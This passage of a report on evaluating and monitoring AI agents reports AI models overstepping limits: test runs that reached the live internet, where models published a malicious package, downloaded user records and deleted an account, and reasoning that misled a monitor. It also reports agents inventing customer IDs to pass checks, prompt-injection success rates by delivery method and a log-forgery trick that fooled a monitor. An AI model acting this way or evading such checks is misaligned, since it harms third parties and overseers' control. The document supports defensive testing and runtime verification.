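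The way an attacker delivers an instruction can matter more than its content, so a result for one kind of attack doesn't show how an agent will respond to others. On Hermes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 47% of the undisguised harmful instructions in LITMUS. The rate fell below 2% when the user claimed that the request was part of an authorised security exercise or a debugging session, presumably because the model recognised the excuse. It rose to about 64% when the attacker had planted a malicious skill file, a set of instructions that the agent loads as part of its own equipment. Hiding the instruction in an ordinary file or web page lowered the rate to 36% or 31% on Hermes but raised it slightly on OpenClaw. DeepSeek-v3.2 became more compliant under all six disguises on Hermes.

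Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company compares its model with its own earlier ones, so a shop can't use these statements to choose between suppliers.

### One attempt or a hundred

A refund agent has to resist every attack, because an attacker needs only one success. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is pass@k from the previous section, with success now meaning harm. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, that chance is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. So even if a supplier reports that its agent resists 99% of attacks, a patient attacker will probably beat it in an afternoon.

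Real attempts are seldom independent. If an agent always resists an attack in 99 situations and always fails in the hundredth, repeating the attack in one of the first 99 achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than these figures suggest. Testers should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for a single attempt.

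Not all developers report how injection results change over repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared how four of them reported injection tests for their spring 2026 models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connected services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Meta reported AgentDojo results but, like OpenAI, didn't show how they changed over repeated attempts. Anthropic's figures may look worse than a competitor's single score simply because Anthropic gave the attacker more chances.

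The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, written before anyone built the defence. It is easy to run and repeat, which makes it good for checking that an update hasn't made an agent worse. But developers can tune a filter to the list, and the attacks become less effective as models change. In an adaptive test, the attacker, who may be a person or another language model, knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure, as a real criminal would. TinyFish cites an analysis of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. That figure is second-hand and combines many different defences, but it's a good reason to distrust a defence if the only evidence for it is that every attack on a static list failed.

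A useful report on an injection test would therefore give the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts, the agent's utility with and without attacks, what the attacker knew, and how long they tried.

### Damage during ordinary work

To test for accidents, a tester writes a legitimate task in which the agent could easily cause harm by mistake. Seah and colleagues asked agents to post messages from a file in which one message contained a password, or to send information to a person when several contacts had the same name. The agent passes the first test if it leaves the password out, and the second if it asks which person the user means. For the refund agent, the tester could put another customer's phone number in an order note and check whether the agent repeats it.

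The institutes in that exercise noticed that agents had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents on 12 routine tasks such as setting up a new employee's accounts. The tests covered five kinds of leak, including failures to recognise that data is sensitive and failures to notice who will receive it. Most earlier research on leaks had dealt with deliberate theft.

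Accident tests also cover agents that go too far in pursuit of a legitimate goal. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments for unauthorised transactions, data loss and attempts to get round controls, and reports that these were significantly less likely than with GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, recounts that in an OpenAI security test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out other results in the system card. In simulations run by outside testers, Astra created fake identities and tried to slip harmful code into open-source projects. The two groups of testers put the model in different situations, so their results are compatible, and neither result measures the model's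 general rate of overreach.

### A joint exercise in nine languages

The exercise that Seah and colleagues describe is the third by what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The participants published papers on it in January 2026, but the work dates from at least July 2025, when Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports no later joint exercise by the network as of November 2026, and notes that the United States took no part in the third. The exercise's results are of little use for judging current models, and the participants said from the start that they cared more about how to run such tests.

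Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks. The team combined tasks from existing benchmarks, including AgentHarm and AgentDojo, with some from Kenya, for a total of 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two unnamed models acted as agents, with simulated tools and few safeguards. Two other models judged the trajectories, and then people labelled them. The human labellers could consult the models' verdicts, but the organisers kept these off the main labelling sheet to limit their influence.

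The larger agent passed 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one passed 14 to 35%, averaging 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both agents or every kind of task. Each agent ran each task only once, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Many of the differences between languages could therefore be due to chance.

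Pass rates in an earlier exercise on chat models had reached 99%. Seah and colleagues take the drop as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but warn that the two exercises used different models and topics. Agents could also fail an honest task by mishandling their tools, which weakens the comparison. About 30% of the honest tasks in English failed in execution. The pass rate therefore doesn't separate technical failures from unsafe behaviour, and Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each threat separately, along with measures that distinguish the two kinds of failure.

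The judges did poorly in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, which reports that one disagreed with people on about 23% of trajectories and the other on 28%. In these disagreements, the judges were usually too lenient. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had already done part of the harm, but a judge might pass it. People also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The participants concluded that testers should settle such cases before the runs begin. French researchers also improved the judge's instructions by removing a question about which of the three threats each task involved, since the testers already knew the answer.

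Translating the tests caused a problem that chat tests don't have. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent can't find the person and fails because of an error in the test. Simulated tools caused similar failures in the English tests. One simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rejected the search syntax that the real site accepts, and agents kept using it.

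The UK institute led a second part, on whether agents could solve hacking exercises. This measures capability, not whether an agent would misuse it. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and the uncertainty in success rates stopped shrinking after about five attempts. But the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate what they could do, which is worse than overstating a dangerous capability. The institute therefore recommends trying out settings on a few tasks first, then checking that every task is solvable. The full report and its summary disagree about which model was hurt by higher temperature, with the report naming model E and the summary model F.

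### When a model takes the situation for a test

Some agents in the joint exercise recognised that the test environment was simulated. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, did so and added advice about using such simulations responsibly. If it complied because it thought the form was fake, its failure is weak evidence of what it would do with a real one. In the English tests, the annotators counted at least two cases of agents recognising the simulation for the larger model and five for the smaller one.

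Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the test as a game and behave worse. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025).

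The problem of models recognising tests has since grown. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effect on its behaviour was modest so far. The news outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

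Test awareness could make the measured rate of harm much too low. Suppose a model does harm in 2% of test runs, recognises 41% of them as tests, and never does harm in those. Its rate of harm in the other 59% is then $0.02/0.59$, or 3.4%, which is a tolerable correction. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognised 90% of the runs, the rate in the rest would be 20%. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on awareness, so we can't tell from that count which correction is right.

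### Tests that reached real companies

In four incidents at Anthropic, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. The company disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, disclosed the fourth and examined the first three in depth.

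In each case, a model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access. An error in the environment, which an outside partner had built, left the internet open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
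- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up. The command for giving up didn't work, and after further attempts to reach the target it broke into a third party's machine.

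In July, Anthropic called these mostly operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the surroundings as simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers then tested those beliefs by restarting the models from points in the original runs and changing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Mythos 5 continued even when the evidence that they were real was clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

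Clear limits on access affected Opus 4.7 more than evidence that the company was real. The model identified the company as real but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. In the unchanged transcript, it acted against the company in about 69% of restarts. Adding a record that the business had existed for years barely changed this (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

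The research model decided to stop in the original run, but when it was restarted from that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs. A tester who saw only the original run would have thought the model more restrained than it was.

Anthropic then built simulations of similar situations, with an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour. In an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. In a second set of tasks, which no model could complete without testing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70%.

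These results suggest that the newer models are safer than Mythos 5, but the percentages don't apply to real use, where impossible tasks and persistent testers are unusual. Also, whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm, they wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped in a real one. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume an environment is simulated when in doubt, because they train mostly in simulated ones. It considers it a fault in itself for a model to conclude that harm is therefore acceptable. That seems right, since the incidents show that a model can mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

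A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors, run on the Mythos 5 transcript afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model kept writing that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Seah and colleagues advise testers to record an agent's reasoning, since it can reveal unsafe intentions that led to no harm. A grader can account for both points by judging the actions before reading the reasoning.

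### Keeping a test inside its environment

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not isolate it, and in these runs the false statement made things worse because it gave the models a reason to dismiss what they saw. The tester should check from inside the environment that nothing outside it responds, both before each run and whenever a partner changes the set-up.

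The instructions should also list the systems the agent may access, which none of the four prompts did. The agent needs a working way to give up. A person, or a monitor that can halt the run, has to watch throughout, because a 34-hour run leaves plenty of time for damage. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it now sets conditions for partners who run models without the usual safeguards.

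Good records matter too. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An initial filter had picked out 9.2 million of those transcripts for a model to review.

Isolation makes a test safer but can also make it less realistic, since an agent that cannot reach anything may guess that it is being tested. LITMUS partly addresses this by running the agent on a real operating system, where its actions have real consequences but the tester can restore the machine. A shop could similarly test an agent on a full copy of its refund software, with invented customers and a payment service that has no connection to a bank.

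Some tests need the live internet, so the agent cannot be isolated from it. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Such tests need explicit limits on what the agent may do, enforced by software outside the agent.

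## Rules about the order and timing of actions

Software outside an agent can enforce a rule only if someone has written the rule precisely enough for a program to check. That is easy to do for a rule about a single tool call, such as a maximum refund, but harder for a rule that links several calls, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity before paying a refund.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of actions. Runtime verification means checking a run against these rules, either as it happens or afterwards from a recording.

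### Three rules for a refund

Let *verified* mean that the identity tool has just confirmed a customer, and let *refund* mean that the payment tool sends money. The symbol □ means "at every step of the run", ◆ means "at this step or an earlier one", and A → B means "if A, then B".

The order rule allows no refund without an earlier identity check:

$$\Box(\text{refund} \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{verified})$$

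The timing rule requires a check that is at most 600 seconds old, in case someone else has sat down at the customer's computer:

$$\Box(\text{refund} \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[0,600]}\,\text{verified})$$

The customer rule requires the check and the refund to concern the same person. It uses a variable $c$ for the customer, and ∀ means "for every":

$$\Box\,\forall c\,(\text{refund}(c) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{verified}(c))$$

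Suppose a customer called Ana proves her identity and then spends over eleven minutes looking for a photo of her broken kettle:

| Time | Event | Order rule | Timing rule | Customer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Identity tool confirms Ana | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 4 s | Agent looks up order 5512 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 700 s | Agent refunds Ana | Holds | Fails: the check is 700 s old | Holds |

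If the agent had instead paid a customer named Ben at 300 seconds, it would have followed the order and timing rules but broken the customer rule.

Even the three rules together leave a gap. Suppose the agent serves both customers in one run, and the identity tool confirms Ben at 650 seconds. A refund to Ana at 700 seconds now satisfies the timing rule, because there is a recent check, and the customer rule, because Ana passed a check at some point. But her own check is still too old. The shop needs one rule that ties the time limit to the customer:

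$$\Box\,\forall c\,(\text{refund}(c) \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[0,600]}\,\text{verified}(c))$$

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

A monitor can work without rereading the whole trajectory at every step. For the order rule, it only has to store whether any check has succeeded. For the combined rule, it stores the time of each customer's latest check. In Ana's run, it stores 0 at the first event and makes no change at the lookup. At the refund, it subtracts 0 from 700 and reports a violation because the result exceeds 600.

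Once a refund has missed its deadline, the verdict that the agent broke the rule is final, because nothing the agent does later can make the refund timely. A verdict that the agent has followed a rule is usually provisional, because the next event may break the rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore uses four verdicts: satisfied for good, violated for good, satisfied for now and violated for now.

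The last of these matters for rules about the future. The shop's policy requires the agent to pass unusual cases to a person. With ◇ for "at this step or a later one", the rule is

$$\Box(\text{unusual} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{escalate})$$

Once an unusual case arrives, the monitor's verdict is "violated for now" until the agent escalates. The agent could still escalate at the next step, so the monitor never reports a definite violation while the run is unfinished, even if the customer waits all day.

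If a rule sets a deadline, such as escalating within 300 seconds, a failure to act becomes a definite violation when the time runs out. The monitor then needs its own clock, because a stuck agent may produce no events. The end of the run also settles whether the agent met its duties. When a session is about to close, Xiao and colleagues' monitor prompts the agent to carry out any pending duty and records a failure if it doesn't.

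### What each kind of logic can express

| Language | What it adds | Example from the shop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | The order of events | A check comes before any refund | Clock time, and data such as the customer's name |
| Metric temporal logic | Time limits | The check is at most 600 seconds old | Whose check it was |
| First-order temporal logic | Data inside events | The check and the refund concern the same customer | Clock time |
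| Metric first-order temporal logic | Time limits and data together | This customer's check is at most 600 seconds old | How likely a future breach is |
| Probabilistic monitor | An estimate of future risk | This run has less than a 95% chance of staying within the rules | Certainty about any single run |

A probabilistic monitor predicts trouble from past runs. Suppose the payment tool times out. In 70% of earlier runs where this happened, the refund agent checked whether the money had gone through, in 20% it escalated, and in 10% it paid again. If the first two responses always ended safely, the chance of staying safe from this point is 90%. A monitor set to raise an alarm when that chance falls below 95% would do so at once, whereas an ordinary monitor would wait until the agent requested the second payment.

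Wang and Wei (2025) build such a monitor in *ProbGuard*. It reduces each recorded moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination of facts follows another to build a Markov chain, a model where the next state depends only on the present one. During a run, it calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes when that probability falls below the threshold.

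In simulated driving, this gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. Prompting household agents to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and they still completed 80% of the tasks they would have completed unmonitored. Halting them cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but reduced task completion further.

Early warning is most useful when stopping takes time, as it does for a car. It is less useful for a refund agent, because the monitor can block a second payment when the agent requests it. The estimates behind the warnings also depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones, so an update to the model can make them wrong.

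### Enforcement at the tool call

To prevent a violation, the monitor has to sit between the model and the tools and judge each call before it runs. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that such a gate keeps every completed action within the rules if four conditions hold:

- Every action with an outside effect passes through the gate.
- The gate handles one action at a time, so that it judges each call against what has actually happened.
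- The gate rejects every call that would break a rule.
- A rejection really stops the call, and so does a failure of the gate.

The proof is short. A run starts with no violation, a rejected call changes nothing, and an accepted call keeps to the rules.

The second condition is easy to miss. If the agent sends two refund requests for the same kettle at once and the gate checks both before either payment completes, neither check finds an earlier refund and both payments go out.

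The gate also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. If the agent requests a refund without a check and the gate blocks it, a monitor that counts attempts will report a permanent violation. It may then reject every later call, including a valid refund requested after a proper check. Ferrando solves this by judging each new call against the completed actions and keeping the failed attempt in the audit log.

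Some violations can be detected only in the state that a call would produce. To catch these, the method in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) first runs each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world. The monitor checks the resulting state, and the real call goes ahead only if that state breaks no rule.

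### Agent-C, step by step

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, published in December 2025, checks calls while the model is still producing them. It works as follows:

1. A developer writes rules about tool calls with words such as *Before*, *After* and *Seq* (for a required sequence). One rule for an online shop requires that before the agent opens an order, it has looked up a customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and that customer owns the order.
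2. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic.
3. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
4. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the facts it needs from the tools, such as who owns the order.
5. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run and passes everything to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for any continuation of the run that would satisfy every rule.
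6. If there is one, the call runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the model's text back to the tool name and has the model write another call.
7. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C puts an error message in its context instead of making the call.

Step 6 requires access to the model's probabilities for each token, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide in full. With their models, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again.

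Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench and added 17 tasks for the shop and 17 for the airline in which the customer wants something forbidden. The shop results, in percent, were:

| Model | Kept to the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Did the forbidden task, alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 | 13.7 | 0 |
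| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 29.4 | 0 |

In one of the forbidden tasks, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

The scores of 100% are expected from Agent-C's design. Kamath and colleagues prove that it never allows a call that makes a violation inevitable, and "kept to the rules" here means the rules as they wrote them. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

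The rise in completed tasks is more surprising, since blocking usually hinders an agent. It is partly due to the measure, which does not count a task as completed if the agent broke a rule. On its own, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in only 37.7% of runs, so its score could not have been higher than that. The rest of the rise may come from replacing a bad call with a good one instead of only refusing it.

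The checks also slow the agent down. Averaged over the shop and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet its remaining duties, because a call passes if the agent could still meet them all later. If the agent tries to finish with a duty outstanding, Agent-C ends the run with an error status.

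### Contract-based supervision

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses contracts with two parts. The assumption states what the agent may rely on in its surroundings, for example that the shop's policy service supplies valid refund limits. The guarantee states what the agent itself must do, for example get approval before a refund and stay within the limit. If a refund goes wrong because the service supplied a bad limit, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

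Software turns each contract into a small machine that reads one event at a time, so checking a call needs no language model. The same machine can block calls during a run or grade a recording afterwards.

They compared this with other ways of enforcing procedures on SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark with seven domains. Some of its tasks are permitted by the written procedure and others forbidden. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

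| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the written instructions stopped only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks, because a monitor can't make the model more capable.

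These results probably overstate how well the method works. SOPBench's procedures already have a clear logical structure, which makes them easier to turn into contracts than most office policies. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, a company where two of the three researchers work.

Grading recorded runs with contracts revealed rule violations that outcome scores miss. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25 to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. Most of this was due to a single rule that forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it succeeded in all four attempts with no violations on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains. Someone therefore has to decide which rules matter before a violation count is of much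 use.

### Formal rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well formal rules pick out attacks. The study replayed existing recordings through MonPoly, an established monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, rather than running agents. The recordings came from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one.

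The monitor checked five general rules, which required approval before any call that destroys something, switches off protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a setting. It flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. In AgentDojo, it flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent, but also 29.3% of the 123 runs with no attack. On the banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of runs with no attack, so it would be useless for deciding which actions to block at a bank.

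The problem is mainly with the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user gives only one instruction, at the start, so nobody can approve the agent's later actions. Without approvals, each rule simply flags every risky kind of call, which a list of keywords could do equally well. In τ-bench, where the customer can answer the agent, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

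A better rule used more of the history, raising an alarm only when the agent paid an account that had not appeared in earlier transaction records. Compared with the general rule about money, it reduced alarms on innocent banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. The alarm rates for innocent runs are rough because there were only 25 such runs.

None of the recordings had real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test time limits only on logs they wrote themselves. With a 24-hour limit on consent, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export at 48. This shows that the language can express time limits, but not how often agents break them. The researchers propose that every recorded event include twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the data, approval, session, state before,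 state after, and how far to trust the source.

### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor for tool calls does not detect when an agent reveals a customer's address in a chat message. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some attackers only wanted to distract the agent, while others wanted it to write something harmful in its reply.

The monitor's results also depend on the software that turns raw calls into events. Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by keywords in tool names, and at first the keyword "ack", for "acknowledge", also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. Three other monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same STAC attacks as MonPoly. This is good evidence that MonPoly applied the formulas correctly, but all four programs used the same converted events,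 so an error in those events could affect them all.

An attacker may be able to write to the log. The rule about familiar accounts accepted any account number that appeared in the format of a transaction record. When the researchers planted one line in that format, 94% of the payments that the monitor had flagged passed as familiar. They then changed the rule to accept a number only if it came in response to a lookup that the agent had made. This stopped the attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the monitor.

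The two versions gave identical results on ordinary recordings and differed only under attack, so a tester who never tried to forge the log would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

Even with a perfect log, a monitor enforces only the rules someone wrote. Agent-C's example rule accepts any email address that leads to the owner of the order. It doesn't check whether the customer supplied the address, so an agent that found it in an old message could satisfy the rule.

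### From policy to formula

Someone has to translate the policy into logic, and a formula can be well formed but wrong. "A refund within 600 seconds of the check" could become

$$\Box(\text{verified} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,600]}\,\text{refund})$$

This is valid temporal logic, but it obliges the agent to pay everyone who proves their identity.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. It found that language models translate requirements into well-formed temporal logic over 90% of the time. There is less evidence on whether the translations have the correct meaning, and it is less encouraging. On one benchmark, GPT-4o produced valid task descriptions in a planning language 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of them had the correct meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

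Those figures are for planning problems rather than temporal rules, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so a shop shouldn't expect three in four formulas to be wrong. Kamath and colleagues got better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the shop rules for Agent-C. With a small Qwen model as the agent, Claude's rules gave the same scores as the hand-written ones, though the comparison covered only one policy.

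Xiao and colleagues have each formula translated back into ordinary language for a person to review. A tester can also run a formula on short invented traces, like Ana's, for which the correct answer is known. A trace in which the customer passes the identity check but isn't owed a refund would expose the mistake above.

The review also used GRADE, a scale from medical research, to rate the certainty of the evidence for the field's nine main claims. It gave a Moderate rating to the claims that language models write well-formed logic and that no agent scored above 60% on one large safety benchmark. It rated the other seven Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

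The review rated every claim about enforcement Very Low, including the early warnings that Wang and Wei reported in simulated driving and the perfect rule-following of systems like Agent-C. Each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The review cites, but doesn't separately grade, Wang and Wei's 65% cut in unsafe behaviour, which comes from a single study of household agents. The grading was somewhat generous, because the reviewers started each claim at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

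Only one person did the review's original screening, and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed. Even so, the low grades it gave are a reason not to apply any of these percentages to a different agent.

### The cost of blocking

A gate that stops bad actions doesn't necessarily leave the customer with a finished task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, split success on τ-bench into two parts. If $R_i$ is 1 when run $i$ ends in the right state and $V_i$ is 1 when it contains a violation, then over $n$ runs

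$$\text{safe success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(1-V_i) \qquad\qquad \text{unsafe success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i V_i$$

Sah and colleagues placed a verifier between the agent and its tools. The verifier intervened in up to 94% of runs, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended in safe success. Agents rarely recovered after a block, with success rates in those runs between nearly zero and 21%. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The researchers call this burden the verifier tax. Most violations came from agents that invented a customer's user ID to get past the identity check.

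In their review, Dantas and colleagues treat this as the most important finding about enforcement and interpret the 94% as a share of unsafe actions. Sah and colleagues describe it as a share of actions in the summary of their paper, but as a share of runs in the body. These measures are very different, because a verifier that steps in once during a run may miss other violations in it.

The experiment's design also explains much of the result. The verifier was the same small language model that acted as the agent, with 9 or 20 billion parameters. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the software ran the third anyway. This gate doesn't meet Ferrando's conditions for prevention.

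Agent-C and ContrAgent, which check exact rules with ordinary software, lost little or no task success. Agent-C's rule also compares the order's owner with the result of a real lookup, so an invented user ID fails. Enforcement therefore doesn't seem to make a loss of task success unavoidable. The loss seems to depend on how the gate works and how well the agent responds to a refusal. To measure it, a tester should compare safe success on the same tasks with and without the gate, because a drop in total success could mean only that the gate had stopped the unsafe successes.

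### After an alarm

Systems usually block a forbidden call and tell the agent why. ContrAgent's message identifies the broken contract and the step that should come first, so the agent can correct itself. In simulated missions to evacuate casualties and deliver supplies, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found that a planner that had not been given the policy broke it in most runs. With a gate that blocked forbidden actions, the planner never broke the policy, and about four in five of the runs in which the gate refused an action still reached an acceptable result.

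If the monitor fails or times out, the software needs a default. A fail-open gate lets the call through, while a fail-closed gate blocks it. A shop would want refunds to fail closed, but could let order lookups fail open if a delay would do more harm than an unchecked lookup.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier state. This works for a database, but an agent can't unsend an email or count on getting back money it sent to a stranger. It can only compensate, for example by warning the recipient or asking the bank to recall the payment.

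Stopping an agent is safe only if its surroundings can be left as they are. Wang and Wei describe a household agent that puts water on to boil, then leaves the kitchen for another job. Halting it at that point would leave the stove on. A safe stop would require first switching off the stove, sending the agent back to the kitchen or calling a person. For the refund agent, it would include checking whether a pending payment went through and telling the customer who will take over.

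Handing a case to a person can go wrong in two ways. To measure both, people first label which test cases need a person. Let $TP$ be the cases that the agent rightly escalates, $FN$ those it should have escalated but didn't, $FP$ those it escalates needlessly and $TN$ those it rightly handles alone. Then

$$\text{missed escalations} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{needless escalations} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

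Suppose 40 of 1,000 requests need a person, and the agent escalates 34 of those and 96 others. It misses 15% of the requests that need a person and needlessly escalates 10% of the rest. Even at that 10% rate, only 26% of the requests that reach staff need a person.

An escalation that comes after the money has been sent should count as missed. In the AgentDojo recordings, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues found that 52.4% of successful attacks triggered an alarm before the final harmful call, usually just one call earlier. Another 17.7% triggered one only at that call, and 29.9% never did. A gate that holds the call can still act on an alarm raised at the final call, but a person reading a dashboard probably can't respond in time.

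How cautious the agent should be depends on what each mistake costs. If a review costs $C_r$, a wrong refund costs $C_w$, and reviewers catch a share $q$ of wrong refunds, then escalating pays off when the chance of a wrong refund exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_r}{q\,C_w}$$

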